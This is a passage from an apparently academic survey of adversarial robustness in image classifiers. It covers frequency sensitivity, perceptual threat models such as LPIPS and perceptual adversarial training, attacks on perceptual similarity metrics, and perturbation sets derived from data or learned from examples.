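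Chen and colleagues conclude that removing middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. But they filtered images only after the attack, so their experiment does not show what would happen if an adversary knew about the filter. The failure of JPEG defences suggests that such an adversary would use the frequencies that remain.

The results for transformers also depend on the dataset and the method. On ImageNet, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while Inception-v3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Chen and colleagues report almost the reverse pattern. Neither result supports a general rule that one architecture uses low-frequency features and the other high-frequency ones.

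Phase may matter as much as frequency. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes experiments in which vision transformers relied strongly on low-frequency phase and lost more robustness than convolutional networks when an attack disturbed it. Since phase determines where a wave's crests fall, such an attack moves coarse structures without changing their strength. A low-frequency feature can still be fragile if it depends on exact positions, as x0 does in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem about rotations and shifts.

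### Diffusion models and vision-language models

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, can help test whether low sensitivity to high frequencies is enough for robustness. The noise used in training has equal energy at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first, where photographs have the least energy. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on a diffusion model's internal representations. The classifier had low sensitivity to high frequencies, much like an adversarially trained network. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it was far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

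CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that CLIP was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies. An ℓ∞ attack restricted to low frequencies needed a radius of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, so CLIP's low-frequency features seem to survive perturbations about eight times as large as its high-frequency features do.

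*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, low-frequency attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time and high-frequency attacks 82.25%. Both rates may be close to the maximum for any attack at this radius, in which case a smaller radius could reveal a difference. Qwen3-VL also had a different task, choosing between answers to a question instead of matching an image to a class description.

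In a separate test by Wani and colleagues, random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whether the noise was limited to low frequencies, limited to high frequencies or spread over both. This is surprisingly high, because rotating the image changed only 12% of the answers and placing misleading text on it changed 19%. The noise test used 400 questions, many fewer than the other tests, so its exact figure is less certain.

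### Can a frequency preference create robustness?

A robust network may be sensitive to low frequencies because using them makes it robust, or because whatever makes it robust also changes which frequencies it uses. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tried to distinguish between these explanations.

Shao and colleagues began with networks that had become more robust to ℓ∞ attacks without adversarial training. During ordinary training, these networks also learned to match recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures. The further along the brain's visual pathway the recordings came from, the more robust the networks were. They attacked each network and measured how the perturbation's energy was distributed across frequencies, in cycles per image.

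| Frequencies (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Earlier research had identified the range from 28 to 56 cycles as critical for human object recognition. That range correlated almost perfectly with robustness, but the range from 7 to 14 cycles correlated negatively, which does not fit a simple preference for low frequencies.

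Shao and colleagues then tried to create the same preferences directly. They trained new networks on datasets in which 30% or 50% of the images were altered. In the altered images, they scrambled the phases at all frequencies outside a chosen range. This left the strength of each wave unchanged but destroyed the patterns the waves formed, so only the chosen range still contained recognisable content.

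The training shifted the networks towards the chosen frequencies. Favouring the range from 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust, and favouring it more strongly reduced robustness further. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, even though it shifted the networks' frequency preferences much further than training on brain recordings had. Favouring both ranges at once, which came closest to the preferences of the brain-trained networks, also reduced robustness.

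These results suggest that the frequency preferences were mostly a by-product of whatever made the brain-trained networks robust. The experiments did not include adversarially trained networks, and other ways of changing a frequency preference might work better. Still, the results agree with those for diffusion models, whose representations had much the same frequency preference as a robust network but only part of its robustness.

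One reason is that a frequency range contains many possible features. Scrambling the phases of other frequencies encourages a network to rely on that range, but the network can use any predictive pattern there, including one that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training encourages the network to use patterns that survive perturbation.

### Predicting robustness from frequency

Frequency is most useful for predicting how a particular trained network will fail. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the energy of adversarial perturbations closely followed each network's gradient across frequencies, and that noise caused the most errors at the frequencies where the gradient was largest. These predictions require access to the network and its data and do not come from a general rule about coarse and fine features.

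To predict which features adversarial training will keep on a new dataset, researchers would need to know how much class signal each frequency range contains. Under ℓ2, they could then use the formula for the robustness radius to make the prediction for linear features. If the signals in a low range have a combined size of 0.4 and those in a high range 0.8, then at a radius of 0.5 the low range contains no robust linear feature and the high range contains at least one. If the two values were swapped, only the low range would contain one. Deep networks can also use non-linear features, for which there is no equally simple formula.

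This result also depends on the adversary having the same budget at every frequency. If the budget were instead scaled to the spread of the data at each frequency, low-frequency coefficients would lose the advantage of varying more, and a fine texture that predicted the label well could be more robust than a coarse shape that predicted it poorly.

A feature that uses only the lowest frequency can still be non-robust to changes outside the ℓp threat models. For example, comparing an image's average red with its average green uses only the constant (zero-frequency) component of each colour channel, but a moderate recolouring can reverse the result.

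## Replacing norms with measures of perceived difference

Faint noise, a slight warp and a mild change of colour can look equally minor to a person but have very different ℓp sizes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed covering them all with a single perturbation set that contains every change too small for people to notice.

### The ideal perceptual threat model

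Let d\*(x, x′) be the true perceptual distance between two images, meaning how different they look to people. Let τ be the perceptibility threshold, the largest distance at which people cannot tell the images apart. The perceptual threat model lets the adversary replace x with any x′ for which d\*(x, x′) ≤ τ. The threshold may vary from image to image.

This set leaves out many changes that preserve the label. For example, a bright sticker on a stop sign is easy to see, but people still recognize the stop sign. Laidlaw and colleagues place such attacks outside the perceptual threat model but inside a broader "unrestricted" one, which covers any image that a classifier and people label differently. A feature that a sticker can reverse may therefore be robust under the perceptual threat model but non-robust under the unrestricted one.

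The ideal set avoids the main problem with large ℓp radii, which is that an allowed change can alter the true label, because people normally give the same name to two pictures they cannot tell apart. The exception is at the border between classes. If a picture of a cat turns into a picture of a dog in steps too small to see, people's answer must change between two pictures that look the same, so no classifier can be both correct and robust along the whole series.

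### How LPIPS measures a difference

Nobody has a formula for d\*, and asking people about every candidate image would be far too slow for an attack. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS passes both images through a trained image classifier and compares the network's internal responses:

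1. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Scale the channels at every position so that their squares add up to 1.
2. Divide the results by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of the grid, so that layers with many positions do not dominate.
3. Join the results from all the chosen layers into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

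Suppose a layer has a 10-by-10 grid and two channels, which respond to one image with 3 and 4 at every position. Scaling to unit length turns these responses into 0.6 and 0.8. If the responses to a second image are 4 and 3 at every position, they become 0.8 and 0.6, and this layer alone gives a distance of √0.08, or about 0.28. If the responses differ in this way at only one of the 100 positions, the distance is about 0.028. If the second image's responses are 6 and 8 everywhere, double those of the first, the distance is zero, because only the proportions between channels matter.

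The original LPIPS also multiplies the channels by weights fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out because the unweighted version matches human judgements nearly as well.

### Attacks and training inside an LPIPS bound

PGD finds the step that most increases the loss, then projects the result back into the allowed set. These operations are easy to compute for ℓp norms but hard for LPIPS, which uses a neural network to define distance.

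For a small change δ, the LPIPS distance is roughly ‖Jδ‖₂, where the matrix J describes how φ responds to each pixel value. The most damaging step of a given LPIPS size is then proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The inverse makes the step large in directions that the LPIPS network barely responds to. Perceptual PGD, the first of two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, repeats this step and moves the image back whenever it leaves the bound.

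The same approximation implies that a linear feature is robust under LPIPS if the LPIPS network responds strongly to the changes that would alter it. An adversary with an LPIPS budget of ε can lower a feature with weights w by up to about ε·√(wᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹w). Suppose moving an image one unit in direction A changes φ by 1, moving it one unit in direction B changes φ by 0.1, and the two effects are independent. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can move the image 0.5 units along A or 5 units along B. It can therefore lower a feature that measures position along B ten times as much as one that measures position along A, whereas an ℓ2 adversary could lower both equally.

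The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the strict bound with a penalty. It looks for an image x′ that maximises

L(x′) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by ten after any round that ends outside the bound.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS bound as Δ. It uses a faster version of LPA that does not force the final image back inside the bound, so some training images fall outside it. One variant of PAT measures distance with a fixed copy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The other uses the network being trained, so the distance measure changes as the network learns.

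### What people noticed

To test LPIPS, Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers an ImageNet photograph and an altered version, for one second each with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers also saw identical pairs and called 4.1% of them different, which is the baseline for the percentages given below for altered pairs.

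| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 (2.4, 4.7, 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG frequencies | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The average LPIPS distance for each attack and bound correlated closely with the share of pairs that workers called different (r = 0.94, using AlexNet). Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated more closely with these judgments than the ℓ2 distance did.

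This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare the visibility of different kinds of attack. But a correlation between averages does not show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular image. Workers also noticed three times as many LPA changes as perceptual PGD changes at the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, so a bound does not determine how visible an attack will be.

### Accuracy against five attacks

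Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and attacked them at the medium bounds. The last column counts an image only if the network withstood all five attacks on it.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
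| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| PAT, own network | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 networks were each trained against one of the five attacks, and the PAT networks were trained against none of them. PAT's advantage over ℓ2 training comes from the warping and recolouring attacks. Against the other three, the more robust PAT network did slightly worse than the ℓ2 network.

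"Unseen" here means that PAT did not use those attack algorithms in training. The changes they make can still resemble the ones used in training, and the method depends on this. On CIFAR-10, the test attacks produced images with an average LPIPS distance of 1.13 from the originals, close to the bound of 1 used to train the AlexNet version.

PAT's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Laidlaw and colleagues had enough compute to compare it with the max strategy. A max network trained against four attacks reached 21.4% union accuracy. PAT reached 21.9% when it measured distance with its own network and 27.8% when it used AlexNet, but the AlexNet version classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the max network. Training with PAT took about a quarter as long as training the max network.

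The PAT networks did badly under the threat model they were trained for. LPA, with a bound of 0.5 measured by AlexNet, reduced the better ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy. Visible changes explain only part of this failure, because workers noticed only 27% of LPA changes at this bound. PAT trained the network to use features that survive five familiar attacks, but few of its correct answers depended on features that survive every change within the LPIPS bound.

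Training with a perceptual distance also gave the best worst-case score, though a very low one, in the benchmark by Dai and colleagues.

### Fooling the distance

LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an adversary can also attack. If a tiny change makes the LPIPS distance large, Δ omits an image that people cannot distinguish from the original. If a visible change leaves the distance small, Δ includes an image it should exclude.

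In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether tiny changes to an image could reverse a similarity measure's ranking. They used BAPPS, a collection of image patches with about 484,000 human judgements (*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, 2026). In its main task, people see a reference patch and two distorted versions and choose the version closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu kept 12,227 cases in which everyone had agreed and tried to alter the closer version so that the measure ranked it as the more distant one. The table shows how often this worked when the measure's original ranking matched people's choice.

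| Measure | PGD, up to about 4/255 | One altered pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

SSIM compares average brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and DISTS is another network-based measure. LPIPS agreed with people more often than the other three on unaltered patches, but it was the easiest to fool with PGD or a single-pixel change. Changes that used warping and noise to fool LPIPS also reversed between 10% and 43% of the correct rankings of other measures, so attackers did not need access to a measure to fool it.

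Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues found in *R-LPIPS* (2023) that ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.05 could push the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set. They call these changes nearly imperceptible. But 0.05 is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and workers in the 2020 study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ changes at only 8/255. The result shows that LPIPS is unstable, but some of the large distances may reflect visible differences.

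The evidence is clearer for DreamSim, a later distance that combines three large vision models and is trained on human comparisons. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim matched human judgments on 96.2% of the comparisons in NIGHTS, a set of detailed synthetic images. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 to the reference image lowered this to 46.3%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and a change of 2 lowered it to 0.9%.

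### Distances that resist attack

R-LPIPS is an attempt to repair LPIPS with adversarial training. It keeps AlexNet fixed and trains only the channel weights, on patches altered by ℓ∞ attacks. Its developers used it to bound attacks on PAT networks for CIFAR-10. With a bound of 0.5, perceptual PGD reduced the AlexNet version to 4.3% accuracy, compared with 26.6% under ordinary LPIPS. They concluded that R-LPIPS leads to stronger attacks. But R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same ℓ∞ changes, so the same bound probably allows larger changes. The developers judged the altered images by eye and did not test them on a panel of viewers.

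LipSim offers a guarantee instead. Its network f is built so that an ℓ2 change to the image can never produce a larger ℓ2 change in the output. Since the outputs also have length 1, and the distance is 1 − f(x)·f(x′), a change δ to one image can alter the distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. When LipSim compares a reference with two candidates x₀ and x₁, its choice is guaranteed up to an ℓ2 radius of

|d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

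If the two candidates are at distances 0.45 and 0.30 from the reference image and their outputs are 0.5 apart, the choice between them cannot change within a radius of 0.3. One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of unaltered NIGHTS comparisons. It guaranteed a correct choice on 66.4% of comparisons at radius 0.14 and 23.5% at radius 0.42.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retested these distances and added their own, based on CLIP networks they had trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The table shows how well each distance agrees with human judgments before and during ℓ∞ attacks of that size.

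| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP, ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Adversarial training made CLIP match human judgements more often, even on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses non-robust features and leaves features that are closer to what images mean. This supports the 2020 proposal's premise that robustness and human similarity judgements are related. On NIGHTS, the new distance is also much more robust to attack than earlier distances. On BAPPS, where the distortions are subtler, its accuracy under attack is still below chance.

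All three repairs still depend on a norm. R-LPIPS and the robust CLIP distance were trained on changes bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, and LipSim's guarantee holds within an ℓ2 radius. A researcher who uses one of them to avoid choosing a norm therefore still relies on the norm its developers chose.

### Who is looking, and at what

Whether a change is visible depends on the viewer and the task. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without showing them the original beside the altered version. The altered images came from six attacks that earlier work had presented as imperceptible, all of which change colours or use diffusion models. Average ratings ranged from −1.69 to −0.52 for the altered images, depending on the attack, and from 0.59 to 1.03 for real ones. None of the attacks came close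 to meeting the researchers' criterion for imperceptibility, a difference of at most 0.2 between the two averages.

Fazlija and colleagues also compared people's ratings with 15 automated measures of the difference between an altered image and its original. Even the most consistent measure rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and for three attacks its correlation was near zero. They conclude that no existing measure of this type is a reliable substitute for human judgement.

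This weakens the case for LPIPS, but it does not directly contradict the correlation of 0.94. Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages across attacks of very different strengths, while the later study compared individual images within each attack, which is a harder test. The viewers also had different tasks, which matters because a blue wall repainted green is easy to spot beside the original but may look natural on its own.

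The later study excluded people who failed a colour-vision test, because they might miss changes of colour. It could not control the resolution of participants' screens. Even the ratings of unaltered photographs depended on context, averaging about 1 in the experiments with the more obvious attacks but only 0.59 in the experiment with the subtlest one, apparently because people had become more suspicious.

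Researchers still often rely on automated measures alone. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combined ten existing attacks, most designed for ℓp norms, and chose the mixture that best fooled a network while keeping SSIM high. On one robust CIFAR-100 network, the attack succeeded 99.77% of the time with an average SSIM of 0.94, where 1 means identical. The network's robustness did not extend to this perturbation set, but without human viewers we cannot tell how many of the changes were visible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) is more careful, and treats a lower LPIPS or DISTS value as lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people would fail to notice the change.

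### What still has to be chosen

For an adversary who has to avoid notice, a perceptual distance is a better basis for a threat model than any single norm, because it covers several kinds of small change at once. The classification of features still depends on the threat model, because someone has to choose the network that measures the distance and the largest distance allowed, and either choice can change the result.

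Laidlaw and colleagues used LPA to attack one PAT network for ImageNet-100 under two versions of LPIPS. The lowest accuracy was 39.6% when LPIPS used the network itself with a bound of 0.25, and 2.4% when it used AlexNet with a bound of 0.5. They doubled the bound for AlexNet because its distances tend to be about twice as large, so the two sets of allowed images should have been similar in size. One likely reason for the gap in accuracy is that an attack bounded by the network itself has to change the network's classification while barely changing the internal responses that produce it.

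The bound used in training matters as much. These are results for CIFAR-10, where the union covers four attacks:

| Distance used in PAT | Bound | Unaltered images | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own network | 0.4 | 84.1% | 4.9% |
| Own network | 0.5 | 82.4% | 21.9% |
| AlexNet | 0.7 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| AlexNet | 1.0 | 71.6% | 27.8% |

When Laidlaw and colleagues enforced the bound of 0.5 on every training image, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Most of the robustness at that setting had come from training images that exceeded the bound.

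With a perfect measure of d\*, we would no longer have to choose a network, but we would still have to choose a threshold and the viewing conditions. Shifting every red and green value by 0.15, or about 38/255, reversed the earlier feature that compares an image's average red with its average green. Most people would probably notice that shift if they had just seen the original, so the feature would count as robust. People who saw only the recoloured picture might accept it as real, and the feature would be non-robust under a threat model based on their judgement.

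## Deriving the allowed perturbations from the data

Threat models based on norms or perceptual distances need a maximum perturbation size, and researchers usually use the same maximum for every image. The training data can suggest a different limit for each image. If a photograph of a cat is far from every photograph of a dog, a classifier can safely ignore larger changes to it than to a photograph of a cat that closely resembles a dog.

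### Voronoi cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, let the adversary move a training image anywhere closer to its starting point than to any training image of another class. This region is a form of Voronoi cell, the region nearer to one point than to any other point in a set.

Consider three training points on a plane: a cat at (0, 0) and dogs at (4, 2) and (−10, 0). Under ℓ2, the cat's cell ends halfway to each dog, so it contains every point (x, y) with

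2x + y ≤ 5 and x ≥ −5.

The cat can move about 2.2 towards the nearer dog, 5 towards the other, and any distance straight down, where there are no dogs. The dogs do not restrict each other, because moving from one to the other does not change the label.

Nobody has to choose a radius, but the cell still depends on the norm:

| Point | ℓ2 distance to cat, nearest dog | In the ℓ2 cell? | ℓ∞ distance to cat, nearest dog | In the ℓ∞ cell? |
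|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0) | 2.20, 2.69 | Yes | 2.2, 2.0 | No |
| (1.9, 1.5) | 2.42, 2.16 | No | 1.9, 2.1 | Yes |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's main argument for cells is that they cover more of the space around the data than balls of a fixed radius. Suppose each class fills a flat surface and the two surfaces are 2 apart. The goal is to correctly classify every point within 0.5 of either surface. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, needs a training point within 1.41 of every place on the surfaces. A classifier that is guaranteed to be right only within 1 of its training points needs one within 0.87. On ten-dimensional surfaces, the closer spacing takes roughly 135 times as many points.

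This comparison assumes that a network may do anything outside the balls it was trained on, but real networks do better. With two-dimensional planes in 502 dimensions, Voronoi training averaged 92% accuracy over a range of radii, and ordinary adversarial training averaged 87%.

The training method approximates the cells:

1. For each training image, find the ten nearest images in each other class.
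2. Change the image step by step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Stop before any step that would bring it closer to one of those images than to its starting point.
4. Train on the result with the original label.

On MNIST, the resulting network was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. At 0.4, it kept 76.3% accuracy, while theirs kept 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 29% accuracy over the radii tested, but the Voronoi network did worse on unaltered images and better under large changes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two attacks, both gradient-based. Because gradient masking is common on MNIST, the true robust accuracy there may be lower.

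For photographs, it would be undesirable for a network to withstand every change within the cells, because it would then have to classify every possible input by its nearest training image. Comparing raw pixels this way works well for MNIST digits but poorly for photographs. In practice, the attack takes a limited number of steps, so it may explore only part of each cell.

### Regions that grow with the distance between classes

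A Voronoi cell depends on which images are in the training set. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines a similar region for the whole data distribution. An input x may move to any x′ that is closer to x than to any input that the Bayes classifier (the most accurate classifier possible) puts in the other class.

Suppose inputs are numbers, and one class contains those from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11, while the other contains those from 2 to 3. The input 1 can move up by 0.5 before it gets closer to the other class, while the input 10 can move down by 3.5. If every input had the same radius, it could be at most 0.5, because with a larger one some points between 1 and 2 would need two different labels. A radius of 0.5 would exclude most of the 3.5 that is possible at 10.

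Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that some classifier is robust throughout these regions and as accurate as the Bayes classifier. No equally accurate classifier can be robust on regions strictly larger around every input. They also prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers approach this robustness and accuracy as the data grow, provided that the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but more slowly than the number of examples. Their experiments used only artificial data, because computing the regions requires knowing the distribution.

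Their definition works with any distance, and the choice of distance can still change a feature's classification. For example, the earlier distribution has one reliable coordinate, x0, and 10,000 weak coordinates, each with mean 0.03y. For a typical input labelled +1, x0 is 1 and the weak coordinates add up to 300. The Bayes classifier changes its answer if that sum falls below −49, or below 49 if x0 is changed to −1. The table uses a smaller version of the region, from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's experiments, in which x′ must be less than half as far from x as from the other class.

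| Distance | Lowest value of x0 | Lowest value of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.97 | 184 |
| ℓ2 | −0.47 | 184 |
| ℓ1 | −248 | 216 |

The coordinate x0 is robust under ℓ∞ and non-robust under the other two norms. The sum is robust under all three, although it was non-robust under a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 0.06. The sum's classification changed because the region derived from the data stops well short of the Bayes classifier's boundary, and the sum provides most of that classifier's evidence.

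The same property can make an invisible feature count as robust. If two classes differed only in a texture too faint for people to see, the regions would shrink until a classifier could safely rely on that texture. This is awkward because invisible patterns of this kind were the original examples of non-robust features.

Other methods adjust the radius during training. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes Customized Adversarial Training, which raises an image's radius until an attack within it succeeds. The radius then depends on the network as well as the data, so the same feature could be classified as robust with one network and non-robust with another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on radii drawn at random from a distribution that someone still has to choose.

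### Scoring a change by its direction

A large change to an image can be harmless in one direction, while an equally large change in another direction can turn a cat into a dog. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threat function called Projected Displacement, which measures how far a change moves an image towards other classes.

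In the ideal version, a direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The threat of a change δ is the distance it covers in an unsafe direction, divided by the distance at which the label changes, for whichever direction gives the highest result. Nobody knows where true labels change, so the practical version uses training images z from other classes:

threat(x, δ) = max over z of max(δ·u, 0) / (β‖z − x‖₂),

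where u is the direction from x to z, scaled to length 1, and β is usually ½. On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 varied images from each of the 999 other classes.

For the cat at (0, 0), moving 2.2 to the right has a threat of 0.88, moving 2.2 to the left has a threat of 0.44, and moving straight down has no threat at any distance. With β = ½, a change with a threat of 1 reaches halfway to z, measured along the line between the two images. The changes with a threat of at most 1 are therefore exactly the ℓ2 Voronoi cell for the chosen images. The formula still uses a norm to measure lengths and angles.

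Muthukumar and colleagues scored many changes to a photograph of a lionfish. The table compares their threat function with ℓ∞ size and DreamSim, a perceptual distance trained on human judgements.

| Change | ℓ∞ | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an image of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
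| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Under ℓ∞, adding strong noise is almost as large a change as replacing the lionfish with something else. Projected Displacement separates the two clearly, since random noise mostly cancels along the line to any particular photograph. But making an image brighter moves it towards every bright photograph of another class. At a threshold of 1, the threat model excludes this brightness change, although the picture still shows a lionfish. A feature that only a change in brightness could reverse might therefore count as robust.

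The pattern was similar for 150 combinations of corruption and strength, each averaged over 5,000 photographs. Projected Displacement and DreamSim could separate most of the corruptions from changes of class, and ℓ∞ could not. But every change of class in this test replaced one whole photograph with another. Small edits that alter the label, like those people made to MNIST digits, would be a harder test.

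Muthukumar and colleagues also tested robust ImageNet networks with ℓ∞ attacks of 16/255, then moved the attacked images back into the set allowed by their threat function. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for the worst. They take the increase as a sign that the threat function removes unsafe changes. However, shrinking a perturbation set cannot lower robust accuracy, and an attack designed for the smaller set might have caused more errors.

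Extra labels can also change the allowed set, as in a variant that counts only changes to the main object's pixels. In one example, a corruption of the background scored 1.4 under the original threat function and 0 under the variant. At a threshold of 1, only the variant allows this corruption, so a feature that depends on the background could be robust under the original function and non-robust under the variant.

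### Learning from examples of acceptable change

Nobody has an exact formula for what fog or evening light does to a photograph, but people can collect examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generative model on pairs of images, each with an original and an altered version. The model, a conditional variational autoencoder, has three parts:

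- The encoder looks at both images and summarises the change as a short list of numbers, called a code.
- The decoder uses the original image and the code to rebuild the altered image.
- The prior network predicts, from the original alone, which codes are plausible. Training penalises codes that differ too much from its predictions.

After training, the adversary can choose any code z up to a certain size, and the decoder g turns it into an image:

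Δ(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

Here z measures how far the code is from the prior network's prediction, relative to the predicted spread. PGD can then search over codes instead of pixels. Wong and Kolter set ε to the smallest radius that covers the codes of all the pairs in a separate validation set.

They trained one model on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption, all at the highest strength. The radius was 28. They tested classifiers at smaller radii, including 3.9, which covers half of the example codes, and 10.2, which covers three quarters.

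| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 90.8% | 74.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training on the learned set gave the highest accuracy under attack, as expected, and only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The ℓp-trained networks also did much better than the ordinary one at radius 3.9, which largely covers changes such as defocus blur and JPEG compression. Some features that survive small pixel changes therefore also survive these.

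The method works for changes that are hard to describe with any norm. Wong and Kolter trained networks to identify the material at each pixel in photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions. Under the worst lighting in the learned set, accuracy was 27.1% after training on the example photographs and 35.4% after adversarial training.

The researcher still chooses the examples and the radius. Reducing the CIFAR-10 radius from 28 to 5 removes fog, frost and snow from the set but keeps JPEG compression and motion blur, so a feature that only fog can reverse would change from non-robust to robust. Wong and Kolter also left out noise because it resembles ℓp perturbations. A feature that faint noise can reverse may therefore be robust to the learned set.

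The allowed perturbations also depend on how the researcher pairs the images. When Wong and Kolter paired corrupted images with one another instead of with the originals, the median code size rose from 3.9 to 10.8. A radius of 5 would then cover a different set of changes, even though the photographs were the same.

Wong and Kolter's theorems show that a well-trained model can closely reproduce the example changes, but not that everything else it produces is acceptable. They argue that it is generally better for the set to be too large than too small, because a larger set will not miss real threats. But a set that is too large can contain images whose true label has changed, and Wong and Kolter judged the attacked images by eye, without a panel of labellers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models of this kind in formal proofs of robustness. Such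 a proof covers whatever the generator can produce, which may not match real fog.

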